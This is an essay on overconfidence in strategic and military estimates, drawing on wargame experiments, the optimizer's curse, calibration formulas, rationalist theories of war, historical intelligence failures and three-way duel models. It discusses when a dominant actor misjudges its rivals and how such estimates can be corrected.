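Dominic Johnson and colleagues tested this kind of judgment in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). Volunteers played the leaders of rival countries in dispute over newly discovered diamonds, and could negotiate, arm or attack. Before playing, they predicted how they would rank among all the players. On average they expected to do better than they did, and those with higher expectations were more likely to attack. The players with the highest expectations tended to do worst. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more. Testosterone was related to expectations across the whole group but not among men or women separately, so the researchers could not distinguish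 its effect from other differences between the sexes.

Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to the dominant actor's problem, since the players had to judge their own rank among many rivals and then decide whether to fight. But they were volunteers in a game, with no staff to advise them and no one's life at risk. The link between confidence and attacking is also only a correlation. A person who likes taking risks might both predict a high rank and start more wars, without the prediction causing the wars.

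A more general objection to evidence of this kind is that most people can rationally believe they are above average, as the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra pointed out in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011). Suppose there are 100 armies, 50 of them good and 50 poor. A good army has a 10 percent chance of failing an exercise badly, and a poor one has a 50 percent chance. After one exercise each, 30 armies have failed, of which 5 are good. The other 70 have passed, of which 45 are good. An army that passed therefore has a 45 in 70 chance, or 64 percent, of being in the better half. So 70 of the 100 armies can rationally believe that they are probably better than average.

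This is a good reason not to call a group overconfident simply because most of its members rate themselves highly. But if the armies are rational, the probabilities they give themselves of being good must still average exactly 50 percent across all 100. Those that failed should give themselves only a 5 in 30 chance, or about 17 percent. Christoph Merkle and Martin Weber used this kind of test in *True Overconfidence* (2011). They asked people for the probability that they held each possible position in the group, and people placed themselves higher than rational updating can explain. Benoît and Dubra's argument also does not account for Friedman's results. In the example, an army that says 64 percent is right 64 percent of the time, while the officials who said 90 percent were right less than 60 percent of the time.

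If each of five actors puts a 60 percent chance on being the strongest, their probabilities add up to 300 percent. That can happen in a single case even if they all reason well, because each has different information. Over many cases, though, the five probabilities should add up to 100 percent on average, because only one actor can be the strongest each time.

### When overconfidence pays

If overconfidence leads to mistakes, it is surprising that it is so common. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, which the journal *Nature* published in 2011, offer an explanation in the form of a mathematical model. Two individuals can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it for free. If both claim it, they fight, each pays a cost c, and the more capable one wins. Each individual sees the other's capability with some random error and makes a claim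 if it believes itself stronger. An overconfident individual adds a fixed amount to its view of its own capability. Its average payoff is:

Expected payoff = P(win a fight) × (r − c) − P(lose a fight) × c + P(claim unopposed) × r

Johnson and Fowler then worked out which level of confidence would spread through a population in which more successful individuals leave more offspring or attract more imitators. When errors follow a bell curve, overconfidence spreads if r/c is above about 0.7, and underconfidence spreads if it is below. Accurate self-assessment is stable only exactly at the threshold. In a simpler version, where each error can take only two values, the prize must be worth at least 1.5 times the cost for overconfidence to be the only stable outcome. The 0.7 threshold was the same with three players. It fell to 0.45 when the cost to winners was a fifth of the cost to losers.

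Overconfidence helps an individual in the model because rivals sometimes don't make a claim. Suppose an individual is evenly matched with its rival, and the rival makes a claim half the time. Half of the individual's claims then succeed unopposed and gain it r. The other half lead to a fight, in which it loses c and has an even chance of winning r. On average a claim is worth 0.75r − 0.5c, which is positive whenever r is more than two-thirds of c. An individual that claims only when it believes it is stronger would pass up some of these worthwhile claims unless it overestimated itself.

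The main objection is that the false belief is useful only because the individual follows a crude rule, which is to make a claim if it thinks it is stronger. An actor with an accurate view of its strength could weigh the expected gain against the expected loss and sometimes make a claim even when it thought itself slightly weaker. It would get the same benefit without deceiving itself. Johnson and Fowler note that their rule produces behavior equivalent to weighing up a risky choice. They present the bias as a shortcut that may have been easier or faster to evolve, but a government with a planning staff does not need it.

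The benefit also depends on the stakes. If a war would cost each side twice what the prize is worth, r/c is 0.5 and underconfidence does better in the model. Johnson and Fowler accept that the cost of war may have risen so much relative to its rewards that a once useful bias now does harm. Evolution favors biases that help on average over many contests, but a state that loses one big war may not get another chance. The best level of bias in the model grows with uncertainty about rivals, so where overconfidence helps at all, it should be strongest against the rivals an actor understands least.

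### Choosing the plan that looks best

In *The Strategist's Curse* (2015), the political scientist Dan Altman described how planners can be too optimistic even if none of them has any psychological bias. A government usually considers several plans for using force and picks the one that looks most promising. Every estimate contains some error, so the plan that looks best is more likely than the others to be one the planners overrated. The problem gets worse as they consider more plans.

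In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler proved the general result for any choice based on uncertain estimates. In their example, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page, three options each have a true value of zero, and the estimates of those values have a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much.

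The disappointment grows with the number of options. Suppose a general staff prepares ten war plans, each with a true chance of success of 50 percent, and its estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best plan will appear to have about a 65 percent chance. If the government is willing to fight at 60 percent, it will usually go to war on a plan whose true chance is only 50 percent.

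In The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Tuck School of Business professor Daniel Feiler* (2017), Feiler suggests a simple remedy, which is to choose the option that looks best and then lower your expectations of it. This works well for a company that has to choose one of several projects, but it is not quite enough for a government that can also choose not to fight. Once the government lowers its expectations of fighting, staying out may be the better choice.

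How far to lower the estimates depends on how accurate they are. If plans of this kind succeed half the time on average, and their true chances vary about as much as the estimates err, the planner should move each estimate halfway back to 50 percent. An estimate of 80 percent becomes 65 percent. Estimates for untested plans have larger errors, so they should move further. For example, if the true chances have a standard deviation of 10 points, a daring plan estimated at 80 percent, give or take 20 points, should fall to 56 percent. A familiar plan estimated at 70 percent, give or take 5 points, should fall only to 66 percent, so it is now the better of the two.

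### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 shows that an actor can correctly judge that it is stronger than its rival and still badly misjudge the result. Russia had more than three times Ukraine's population and roughly ten times its military budget. On the first day, its airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, while armored columns advanced on the capital from Belarus. Russian planners seem to have assumed that the Ukrainian government would collapse within days, but it survived, and by early April Russian forces had withdrawn from all of northern Ukraine.

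Russia was the stronger country on the usual measures, so its leaders were not guilty of overplacement in the strict sense. But they overestimated what their own army could do and underestimated how hard Ukrainians would fight. They also appear to have been overprecise, because the advance on Kyiv made little provision for a long war. The case fits the strategist's curse too. Russia could have kept up its threats or attacked only in the east, but it chose the most ambitious option, which also depended most on an untested assumption about how Ukrainians would react. How Russian leaders compared these options is not well documented, so this reading is only plausible.

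Much of the mistake came from counting troops and equipment while giving too little weight to organization and morale, which were harder to see. An isolated president whose subordinates brought only good news was probably also part of the cause, but American officials, who had no reason to flatter Russia, also warned that Kyiv could fall within days.

RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, places the invasion in a line of overconfident wars that goes back to ancient Greece. It quotes the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's finding that some false optimism about relative power preceded every major war since 1740. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that false optimism causes wars. Most wars have a loser, so a historian can nearly always find someone who expected too much. One would also need to know how common false optimism was in crises that ended peacefully.

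### A procedure for correcting the estimate

The best time to correct an estimate of relative strength is before anyone has settled on a plan, because an estimate made afterward is likely to support the plan. In *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011), Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney argue that people become prone to different biases once they have made a decision. They use this to explain why states are often fearful in peacetime but overconfident on the eve of war.

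A leader can counter the bias toward agreement that Friedman found by asking for each actor's chance of being first and checking that the answers add up to 100 percent. If a staff gives its own side 70 percent and each of the four rivals 20 percent, the total is 150 percent. Scaling the estimates down so that they total 100 percent lowers its own side's chance to 47 percent.

The next step is to look for a base rate, meaning how often similar judgments have been right. Few actors have believed themselves 25 percent stronger than each of four rivals, so a direct base rate for being first would be unreliable. But most governments have old estimates of quantities such as a rival's ships, missiles or industrial output, and later learned the true figures. Comparing the two provides many more cases, and shows how large the errors typically are and whether the staff tends to underrate rivals.

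The same records can be used to calculate calibration scores, but Mandel and Irwin (2021) found in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organizations do not keep such scores. Friedman reports that American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted keeping them because they could expose analysts to excessive criticism. Lack of time is a weak reason not to keep them, since his surveys and feedback took about twenty minutes per group.

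A staff that knows its own record can adjust its probabilities. Mandel and Barnes used this formula:

Corrected probability = fᵃ ÷ (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here f is the original probability. The formula makes probabilities more extreme if a is greater than 1 and moves them toward 50 percent if a is less than 1. For the Canadian analysts the best value was 2.2, which cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Setting a to 2.2 would raise the dominant actor's 91 percent chance of exceeding one rival to more than 99 percent, while setting it to 0.5 would lower that chance to 76 percent. The wrong correction is worse than none, and Mandel and Barnes warn other organizations against copying the Canadian correction without first studying their own forecasts.

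People outside the planning staff should then review the estimate. They should see the evidence before the conclusion, because someone who starts from a finished estimate tends to adjust it too little. They should also have no stake in a particular plan and hold views that differ from the staff's. Friedman notes that discussion among people who already agree can make their errors worse. An AI system could be one of the reviewers, but it may also be overconfident and needs the same scoring.

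Finally, the planner should widen the ranges to match the accuracy of past ones. With a standard deviation of 15, the dominant actor's 90 percent range for each rival runs from about 55 to 105. If only two-thirds of its past 90 percent ranges contained the true value, the standard deviation should have been about 25. If only half did, as in the worst results that Soll and colleagues mention, it should have been about 37. The table again assumes a known strength of 100 and independent errors.

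| Past 90 percent ranges that held the true value | Standard deviation to use | Chance of exceeding one rival | Chance of exceeding all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 | 91% | 68% |
| 68% | 25 | 79% | 39% |
| 50% | 37 | 71% | 25% |

With the standard deviation at 25, the dominant actor is still more likely than any given rival to be the strongest. But the expected strength of the strongest rival has risen from 95 to about 106, so the actor should now expect to be slightly weaker than that rival.

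Uncertainty about its own strength makes less difference here than before. If the dominant actor's own figure also has a standard deviation of 25, its chance of being the strongest rises slightly, from 39 to about 43 percent, because it might also be much stronger than it thinks. But wider ranges do not correct estimates that are consistently off in one direction. If its true strength is 95 and the standard deviation for its rivals is 25, the chance is only 28 percent.

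Widening the ranges can also be a mistake. A staff as cautious as the Canadian analysts should narrow its ranges, and widening them could lead the dominant actor to spend money on unnecessary strength. With a standard deviation of 25, the actor needs a strength of about 129, rather than 109, to be 90 percent sure of being first.

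## Hidden strength, bluff and what rivals' behaviour reveals

A staff that has corrected for its own overconfidence can still misjudge a rival, because the rival has reasons to hide or exaggerate its strength. The rival's actions can therefore be better evidence of its strength than its statements or displays.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. He attributed these disagreements to national moods and to leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked whether leaders who reason well could also disagree about their relative strength.

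### Why rivals do not share what they know

Suppose, as Fearon does, that two states have to divide $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and the winner takes the whole $100. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each side is certain it would win, war is worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can give both sides $80.

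Leaders who reason well from the same evidence should reach the same estimate. They can therefore rationally disagree only if one side has private information, meaning something relevant that the other does not know, such as the quality of its troops, its war plans or what an ally has promised. An AI company's unreleased model is also private information.

Private information alone does not explain war, because both sides could avoid the costs of fighting by sharing what they know and settling. Fearon argues that each side also wants good terms. A weak state exaggerates its strength to get them, and a strong state may hide its strength because a plan is less likely to work if the enemy knows about it. If a state can get better terms by announcing that it will fight, it will announce this whether or not it is true, so the other side learns nothing from the announcement.

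In July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Austria's plans to crush Serbia. Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned that his country would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it barely affected German thinking, because Russia would have said the same if it had been bluffing.

Japan had the opposite problem in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately, so the two estimates added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It could hardly have proved this to Russia without revealing a plan that relied on striking first. Russia kept refusing serious concessions over Korea and Manchuria,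 and Japan attacked.

An action is more believable than words if it would be too expensive or dangerous for a bluffer. Fearon's examples are building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. But mobilizing troops is convincing partly because it raises the risk of war, and it sometimes does lead to war.

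### How much disagreement it takes

The political scientist Branislav Slantchev gives a simple condition for mutual optimism. Two countries, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, and A is more likely to win if B is weak:

(qA − qB) × (pH − pL) > cA + cB

Here pH is A's chance of winning if B is weak, and pL is its lower chance if B is strong. A believes B is weak with probability qA, while B believes it is weak itself with probability qB. The costs of war to the two sides, as shares of the prize, are cA and cB. The left side is the disagreement about B's strength multiplied by how much that strength changes A's chance of winning. If it is larger than the total cost of war, no peaceful division gives each side at least as much as it expects from fighting.

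Suppose A would win 80 percent of the time against a weak B and 40 percent against a strong one, and war would cost each side 0.1. A is 90 percent sure that B is weak. B knows its own army better and puts the chance that it is weak at only 20 percent. The gap between their beliefs (0.7) times the gap between A's odds of winning (0.4) is 0.28, which exceeds the total cost of 0.2. A expects to win 76 percent of the time and B expects to win 52 percent, so after costs they value war at 0.66 and 0.42. These add up to 1.08, which is more than the 1 they have to divide.

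If better intelligence lowers A's confidence that B is weak from 90 to 60 percent, the left side falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is less than 0.2. A now values war at 0.54, and B still values it at 0.42. A and B still disagree, but their estimates are close enough that both would do better with any deal that gives A between 54 and 58 percent of the prize.

Models of conflict often assume that an actor's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength. In the numerical example, this gives the dominant actor a 61 percent chance against one rival if the rival's true strength is 65, one standard deviation below the estimate, and 51 percent if it is 95, one above. Even if the dominant actor is certain of the lower figure for the rival's strength and the rival is certain of the higher one, their estimates of the dominant actor's chance differ by only 0.09, so a modest cost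 of war is enough to leave room for a deal. With a standard deviation of 37 instead of 15, as for the worst-calibrated staff, the difference is 0.24. Poor estimates of rivals therefore make it much easier for the two sides to disagree too widely for any settlement.

### What a willingness to fight reveals

Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War*, object that leaders who reason well should not stay optimistic in this way. They use a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee, and the player with the higher number wins one point while the other loses one. If either declines, nothing happens.

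If Bob rolls a 4, he should decline to play, even though a 4 beats three of the six possible numbers and loses to only two. Alice would decline with a 1, 2 or 3, so if she agrees to play, she has at least a 4 and Bob can at best tie. For the same reason, Alice should decline with a 4. Players with a 5 should then decline too, because only players with a 5 or 6 are still willing to play. Once the players with a 5 drop out, a player with a 6 can only tie with another 6 and lose the fee, so nobody plays.

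A leader with an encouraging report on their own army is in Bob's position. If the rival is also willing to fight, it has probably had an encouraging report too. Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational leaders if war requires both sides to stand firm and either can choose a settlement instead.

Leaders may not reason this carefully. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) shows that a player who misses a related connection, between the size of the prize and the chance of winning it, will overrate war. Suppose each of two countries has either 100 units of wealth or nothing, with equal chances. The winner of a war gets all the wealth minus a cost of 5, and a rich country beats a poor one 90 percent of the time. On average, a rich country has a 70 percent chance of winning, and the prize is 145. Multiplying these averages makes war seem worth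 101.5, slightly more than the 100 the country already has. But the bigger prize comes from a rich rival, which is harder to beat, so war is worth only 91.5.

In a later paper, *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), Fey and Ramsay let either side start a war by itself. In one example, each country has poison gas, gas masks or neither, with equal probability. A country with gas wins 90 percent of its wars against one that has neither, but only 30 percent against one with masks. All other wars are even. Peace gives each side half the prize. If war costs each side 5 percent of the prize, countries with gas and countries with masks both still expect slightly more than half of it from fighting a rival whose equipment they don't know.

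Only countries with gas attack. Masks help only against gas, and a rival with gas would already have attacked. Two countries with masks therefore stay at peace even though both are optimistic, so mutual optimism is not sufficient for war. Nor is it necessary, because a country with gas attacks one with neither gas nor masks, and the victim was never optimistic.

Two countries can end up at war even if both expect war, on average, to be worse than peace. Suppose two-thirds of countries are sound and the rest are weak. A sound country has a 65 percent chance of beating a weak one, all other wars are even, and war costs each side 10 percent of the prize. A sound country then wins 55 percent of the time on average, so after costs war looks worse than peace. But if it expects every sound rival to attack, it will conclude that a rival that holds back is weak and therefore worth attacking. All the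 sound countries then attack. Peace is also possible, and which outcome occurs depends on what each side expects of the other.

### The reply and what remains in dispute

Slantchev and Tarar object in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that the original proof lets one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. If a satisfied state could always prevent war by continuing to talk, it would never have to concede anything, but Russia could not prevent war with Japan this way in 1904.

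They use a model in which one state makes a single offer, and the other accepts it or fights. Suppose the state that receives the offer would win 75 percent of the time if it is strong and 25 percent if it is weak, and war costs each side 0.1. An offer of 65 percent of the prize would satisfy either type. An offer of 15 percent would satisfy only a weak one, but leaves much more for the state making the offer. The low offer is the better choice if the probability that the other state is strong is below:

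(0.75 − 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.71

War follows if the state gambles on the low offer and its rival is strong. Slantchev and Tarar call both sides optimistic in that case, and conclude that mutual optimism is necessary and sufficient for war in their model. The state may remain optimistic even after a refusal. If there is a third, moderately strong type of rival, a refusal rules out only the weakest type, and the state may reasonably gamble again with a slightly better offer.

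Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, answered that this stretches the meaning of optimism. The numbers above support them. If the state making the offer is 70 percent sure that its opponent is strong, it still gambles on the low offer, although it gives itself only a 40 percent chance of winning a war. Slantchev's own condition also fails here, because 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 is less than the total cost of 0.2. By their own estimates, there is a deal that both sides would prefer to war, but the state making the offer finds the low offer slightly more attractive. It seems odd to call a resulting war a product of mutual optimism.

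Fey and Ramsay compare mutual optimism to two students sharing an office. The light may be on when both are there, but one student is enough to switch it on. They argue that optimism on one side is likewise enough to create a risk of war. They also show that Slantchev and Tarar's result no longer holds if the state making the offer has even a little private information of its own.

Much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as optimism and whether war requires two willing sides. Both camps accept that private information can lead rational leaders into war. For a planner, Fey and Ramsay's most useful point is that a rival's willingness to fight is evidence about its strength. Slantchev and Tarar are right that this evidence does not guarantee peace, because it may arrive too late for anyone to make a better offer.

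### Admirals and secret allies

Researchers can rarely observe what leaders believed before a war, and have even less evidence about wars that never happened. David Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, avoided this problem by studying the results of naval battles in the age of sail. An admiral who did not want to fight could usually sail away, and he lost little by leaving because the patch of sea had no value. But a change of wind during the chase could prevent his escape.

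If a fleet with fewer guns chose to fight, its admiral probably knew of some advantage that wasn't reflected in the gun count. Visible strength should therefore be a poor predictor of who won when both fleets chose to fight, though it should still help predict the winner when one of them could not get away.

Lindsey collected 92 British battles from 1650 to 1833 with at least four ships on each side. Both fleets chose to fight in 34. In another 20, one fleet tried to flee and the other caught it. In the remaining 38, at least one fleet was trapped, was protecting a convoy or had orders to fight whatever the odds. He then compared each fleet's share of the guns with the share of enemy ships it sank or captured.

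| Type of battle | Number | Extra share of enemy ships sunk or captured for each 10-point rise in share of guns |
|---|---|---|
| Both fleets chose to fight | 34 | 1.3 points |
| One fleet fled or could not leave | 58 | 14.8 points |

Guns did predict the results of the 58 battles, so they were not simply a poor measure of strength. When only one side could choose whether to fight, it sank or captured 45 percent of the enemy's ships on average, so admirals seem to have chosen their battles well. The Earl of Torrington, for example, met 75 French ships with 56 English and Dutch ones off Beachy Head in 1690. His officers unanimously wanted to avoid a battle, but the queen ordered him to fight, and he lost badly.

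Thirty-four battles is a small sample, so the true effect of guns in them could be much larger than 1.3 points. The difference between the two groups is much better established. The results also apply less directly to states, which usually lose territory or influence by backing down. A weak state may therefore fight where a weak fleet would have sailed away, so its refusal to back down reveals less about its strength.

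Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub studied states more directly in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016). They used secret alliances as a measure of private information, because a state with a secret ally is stronger than its opponent realizes. As they expected, secret alliances and conflict tended to go together. In the numerical example, suppose the rival at 80 has a secret ally that would add 30. The dominant actor, counting 100 against 80, gives itself a 56 percent chance of winning, while the rival, counting 110 against 100, gives itself 52 percent. These add up to 108 percent, so no deal will satisfy both sides if their combined losses from fighting would be less than 8 percent of the prize.

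Lindsey points out that a state already planning a war has more reason to make a secret alliance, so the alliance may not cause the conflict. The study also cannot distinguish rational from irrational optimism, since a secret ally might lead a state to overestimate its strength. But a planner should worry about a rival's secret alliance under either explanation.

### Two intelligence failures

When Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, its leaders expected to win within months. Franz Halder, the chief of the army general staff, wrote in his diary on 3 July that the campaign had practically been won in two weeks. On 11 August he wrote that the Germans had reckoned with about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. The Germans had not recognized that the Soviet Union could mobilize reserves and form new divisions faster than the German army could destroy the old ones.

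Germany underestimated the Soviet Union partly because of Soviet secrecy, but also because the Red Army's poor performance against Finland in 1939–40 fitted what German leaders already believed. The tank general Heinz Guderian had published a high estimate of Soviet tank numbers in 1937. By his account, Hitler told him in August 1941 that he would not have started the war if he had believed the estimate. Soviet behavior before the invasion gave little sign of the country's strength, because Stalin was trying to avoid war and kept delivering grain and oil to Germany. Germany also made no demand that the Soviet Union could have refused, so it learned how strong its opponent was only by fighting it.

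The United States made the opposite mistake in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence projected that the Soviets would have hundreds within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap." President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, but much of his evidence came from secret spy flights. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which put the United States well ahead.

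Khrushchev's behavior had hinted that he had fewer missiles than he claimed. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. A leader with that many missiles might have pressed harder, though Khrushchev could have had other reasons to hold back.

Germany's mistake led it into a war that destroyed the regime. The American mistake was much less damaging, leading the country to spend money on missiles it might not otherwise have built. The buildup was still somewhat dangerous, because the growing American lead was probably one of Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962.

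### What a rival that refuses must believe

If a rival that looks weaker does not back down, a planner should ask what the rival must believe for that to make sense. The rival may have forces or an ally that the planner has missed, or it may accept that it is weaker but expect to last longer.

In *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (2024), Alexandre Debs models a war of this kind. The strong side makes a harsh demand, hoping that a war would crush its opponent and make later concessions unnecessary. The weak side refuses, hoping to survive the first blow and then find that the strong side lacks the will to continue. Debs applies the model to Japan, which in 1941 attacked the United States, a country with several times its resources. If a rival is counting on the dominant actor to tire, the dominant actor may have estimated the rival's strength correctly, and more intelligence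 about the rival's forces would not explain the refusal.

A rival may also refuse because it expects a concession to invite further demands. Debs discusses Todd Sechser's argument that strong states find it hard to promise restraint, so weak ones fight to build a reputation for toughness. But in Debs's own model this distrust does not cause war by itself, because the weak side can ask for better terms at the start. If a rival refuses out of distrust, the dominant actor should improve its offer or make its promises more believable, since more threats could make the problem worse.

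How much a refusal reveals about a rival's strength depends on how often a weak rival would also refuse. In the numerical example, the dominant actor estimates a rival's strength at 80 and believes there is about a 25 percent chance that its true strength is above 90. Suppose a rival that strong would refuse a certain demand 80 percent of the time. The table shows what the dominant actor should conclude if one of the four rivals refuses.

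| How often a rival below 90 would refuse | Chance this rival is above 90 | Chance of exceeding this rival | Chance of exceeding all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 91% | 68% |
| 30% | 47% | 83% | 62% |
| 5% | 84% | 70% | 52% |

If weak and strong rivals would refuse a demand equally often, as they might if it is outrageous, a refusal is not evidence of strength. Refusal of a modest demand that weak rivals almost always accept is much stronger evidence. With the middle row's figures, if all four rivals refused for independent reasons, the chance of being first would fall to 47 percent.

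The planner should write down these refusal rates before making the demand, because it is tempting to dismiss any refusal as bluster afterward. It should also decide in advance what better offer to make if the rival refuses, and leave time to make it.

If a rival gives way, the dominant actor can be more confident that it is the stronger of the two. On the middle row's figures, the probability would rise from 91 to 97 percent. The increase should be smaller if the rival is growing quickly, because the rival may be giving way now so that it can resist later from a stronger position.

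## Why the strongest can still lose to several rivals

An actor can be certain that it is the strongest and still do badly, because its lead gives its rivals a reason to act against it before they act against each other. Game theorists study this with the truel, a duel among three people.

### The three-way duel

Flitney and Abbott work through the standard version of the three-person duel in *Quantum two and three person duels*. Alice hits her target one time in three, Bob hits two times in three, and Charles never misses. They shoot in that order, choosing their own targets, until only one is alive. A player may also fire in the air.

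Bob and Charles will aim at each other, because each would rather face Alice in the final duel. If Alice kills Bob, Charles shoots next and kills her. If she kills Charles, she has to fight Bob, who shoots first. If she fires in the air, one of the two men will soon be dead and she will have the first shot at the other.

To compare these options, she needs to know her chance of winning a duel with Bob if she shoots first. She hits with her first shot one time in three. Two times in nine they both miss and start again. Her chance P satisfies P = 1/3 + 2/9 × P, which gives 3/7. If Bob shoots first, she has to survive his shot before she gets hers, so her chance is 1/3 × 3/7 = 1/7.

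Now suppose that she fires in the air. Two times in three, Bob kills Charles and she duels with Bob. One time in three, Bob misses, Charles kills him, and she has a single shot at Charles before he kills her. The chances of survival are:

Alice = 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or 40 percent

Bob = 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63, or 38 percent

Charles = 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63, or 22 percent

Alice, the worst shot, is the most likely to survive, and Charles, the perfect shot, is the least likely. If Alice tried to hit someone instead of missing on purpose, her chance of survival would fall to 31 percent when aiming at Charles and 26 percent when aiming at Bob.

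### What the result depends on

The result depends heavily on the rules. The table changes one rule at a time, keeping the same three players.

| Version of the duel | Alice survives | Bob survives | Charles survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, then Bob, then Charles | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Charles shoots first | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| Chance decides who shoots each time | 29% | 33% | 38% |
| Alice agrees to aim at Charles | 31% | 54% | 15% |
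| Alice and Bob both aim at Charles and stop once he is dead | 85% | 78% | 15% |
| It takes two hits to kill Charles, and both others aim at him | 28% | 13% | 59% |

Firing order matters most. If Charles can shoot first, he kills Bob and then has to survive only one shot from Alice. But the best shooter can be the least likely to survive even without a fixed order. Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* considers three players who hit 100, 80 and 50 percent of the time, with chance deciding who shoots. The best survives 29 percent of the time, the second best 35 percent and the worst 36 percent. If all three picked their targets at random, the best would survive 43 percent of the time, so the others lower that player's chance of survival by 14 percentage points when they choose to aim at the best player.

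An agreement to attack Charles helps Bob at Alice's expense, so she should refuse it unless Bob also promises to stop shooting afterward. Both would then be much safer, but either could break the promise once Charles is dead. According to *Truel in the Sun* (2020), the game theorists Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams studied many versions of the game and found that pacts are fragile and the best marksman is weak under a wide range of rules, though small changes, such as to the number of rounds, can change the best play a lot.

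The players also have to want to fight to the end. If three players never miss and have unlimited ammunition, whoever kills first becomes the survivor's only target, so nobody shoots and everyone lives. A known last round would remove the threat of retaliation that protects them.

Charles is vulnerable because one hit eliminates him. If he could take a hit and keep shooting, his chance would be 59 percent even with both others aiming at him. A leader can also do better by absorbing its rivals instead of eliminating them. In another version by Amengual and Toral, a hit converts the target to the shooter's side, and the best player in their example ends up with everyone on its side 39 percent of the time.

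More rivals make the leader's position worse. Suppose a dominant actor has a strength of 100 and four rivals have 80 each, chance decides who shoots each time, and each actor's chance of a hit is proportional to its strength. If everyone aimed at random, the dominant actor would be the last survivor 24 percent of the time, which equals its share of total strength. That falls to 1.5 percent if everyone aims at their strongest opponent. With a strength of 79, it would win about half the time, because its rivals would aim at each other until only one was left.

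No government should disarm because of that calculation. States cannot tell 79 from 80, they rarely destroy each other, and they can keep arming throughout a contest. But the model does isolate how many of the others would target the dominant actor, which the chance of being first leaves out.

### Which two of three will combine

In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a theory of who will join whom in a group of three. Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, lists its four assumptions. First, a stronger member can control a weaker one and will try to. Second, members prefer controlling two others to controlling one, and one to none. Third, a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. Fourth, if a strong member tries to force a weak one into a bad coalition, the weak one will look for a better coalition against the strong one.

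If three actors have strengths of 100, 80 and 80, Caplow predicts that the two weaker rivals will combine against the leader. A rival that joined the leader would control the other rival but would itself be under the leader's control. If the two rivals joined each other, they would be equals, and together they would be stronger than the leader.

Other strengths give other predictions:

- With 100, 80 and 60, the actor at 80 will not join the leader, but the actor at 60 might join either of them. Caplow's assumptions do not settle which.
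- With 100, 50 and 50, the two weaker actors can block the leader but not control it, so each does better by joining it.
- With 100, 40 and 40, the leader is stronger than the other two together. They gain nothing by combining and the leader has no need of an ally, so no coalition forms.

Shenoy restated the theory as a mathematical game and recovered every coalition Caplow had predicted. The game also allowed others when the leader was at least as strong as its two rivals combined.

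The most useful case for a planner is three powers with strengths of 100, 80 and 60. The leader's best target for diplomacy is the weakest power, since the middle one has a strong reason not to ally with the leader. The least reliable assumption is that allies' strengths add up, which Brooks and Wohlforth dispute for China and Russia. Caplow also assumes that actors want control for its own sake, whereas a small country may care more about being left alone.

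### Balance of power and balance of threat

Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the standard statement of balance-of-power theory, expected something similar among states. No authority stands above them to protect the weak from the strong. A state that joins the strongest power has to trust it to behave well after victory, so states that are free to choose tend to join the weaker side. *Bandwagoning for Profit* quotes Waltz on the consequence for leaders: "In international politics, success leads to failure." States can also balance without alliances. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024) calls it internal balancing when a state builds up its own forces and external balancing when it finds allies.

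The Cold War is hard to explain with Waltz's theory. The United States was the strongest state, yet most of the other rich countries allied with it against the weaker Soviet Union. Stephen Walt explained this in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) by arguing that states balance against threats. The threat from a state depends on its total power, how close it is, how well its forces can attack and how aggressive its intentions look. The Soviet Union was weaker than the United States but had a huge army in the middle of Europe.

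Walt's version fits more cases, partly because it includes more factors. Intentions are hard to measure separately from the alliances they are meant to explain, and a historian who knows that two states allied against a third can usually find something threatening about the third. But Walt's version gives a planner more options than Waltz's, because a leading state can decide which forces to build and where to put them, even though it cannot easily make itself weaker or move farther away.

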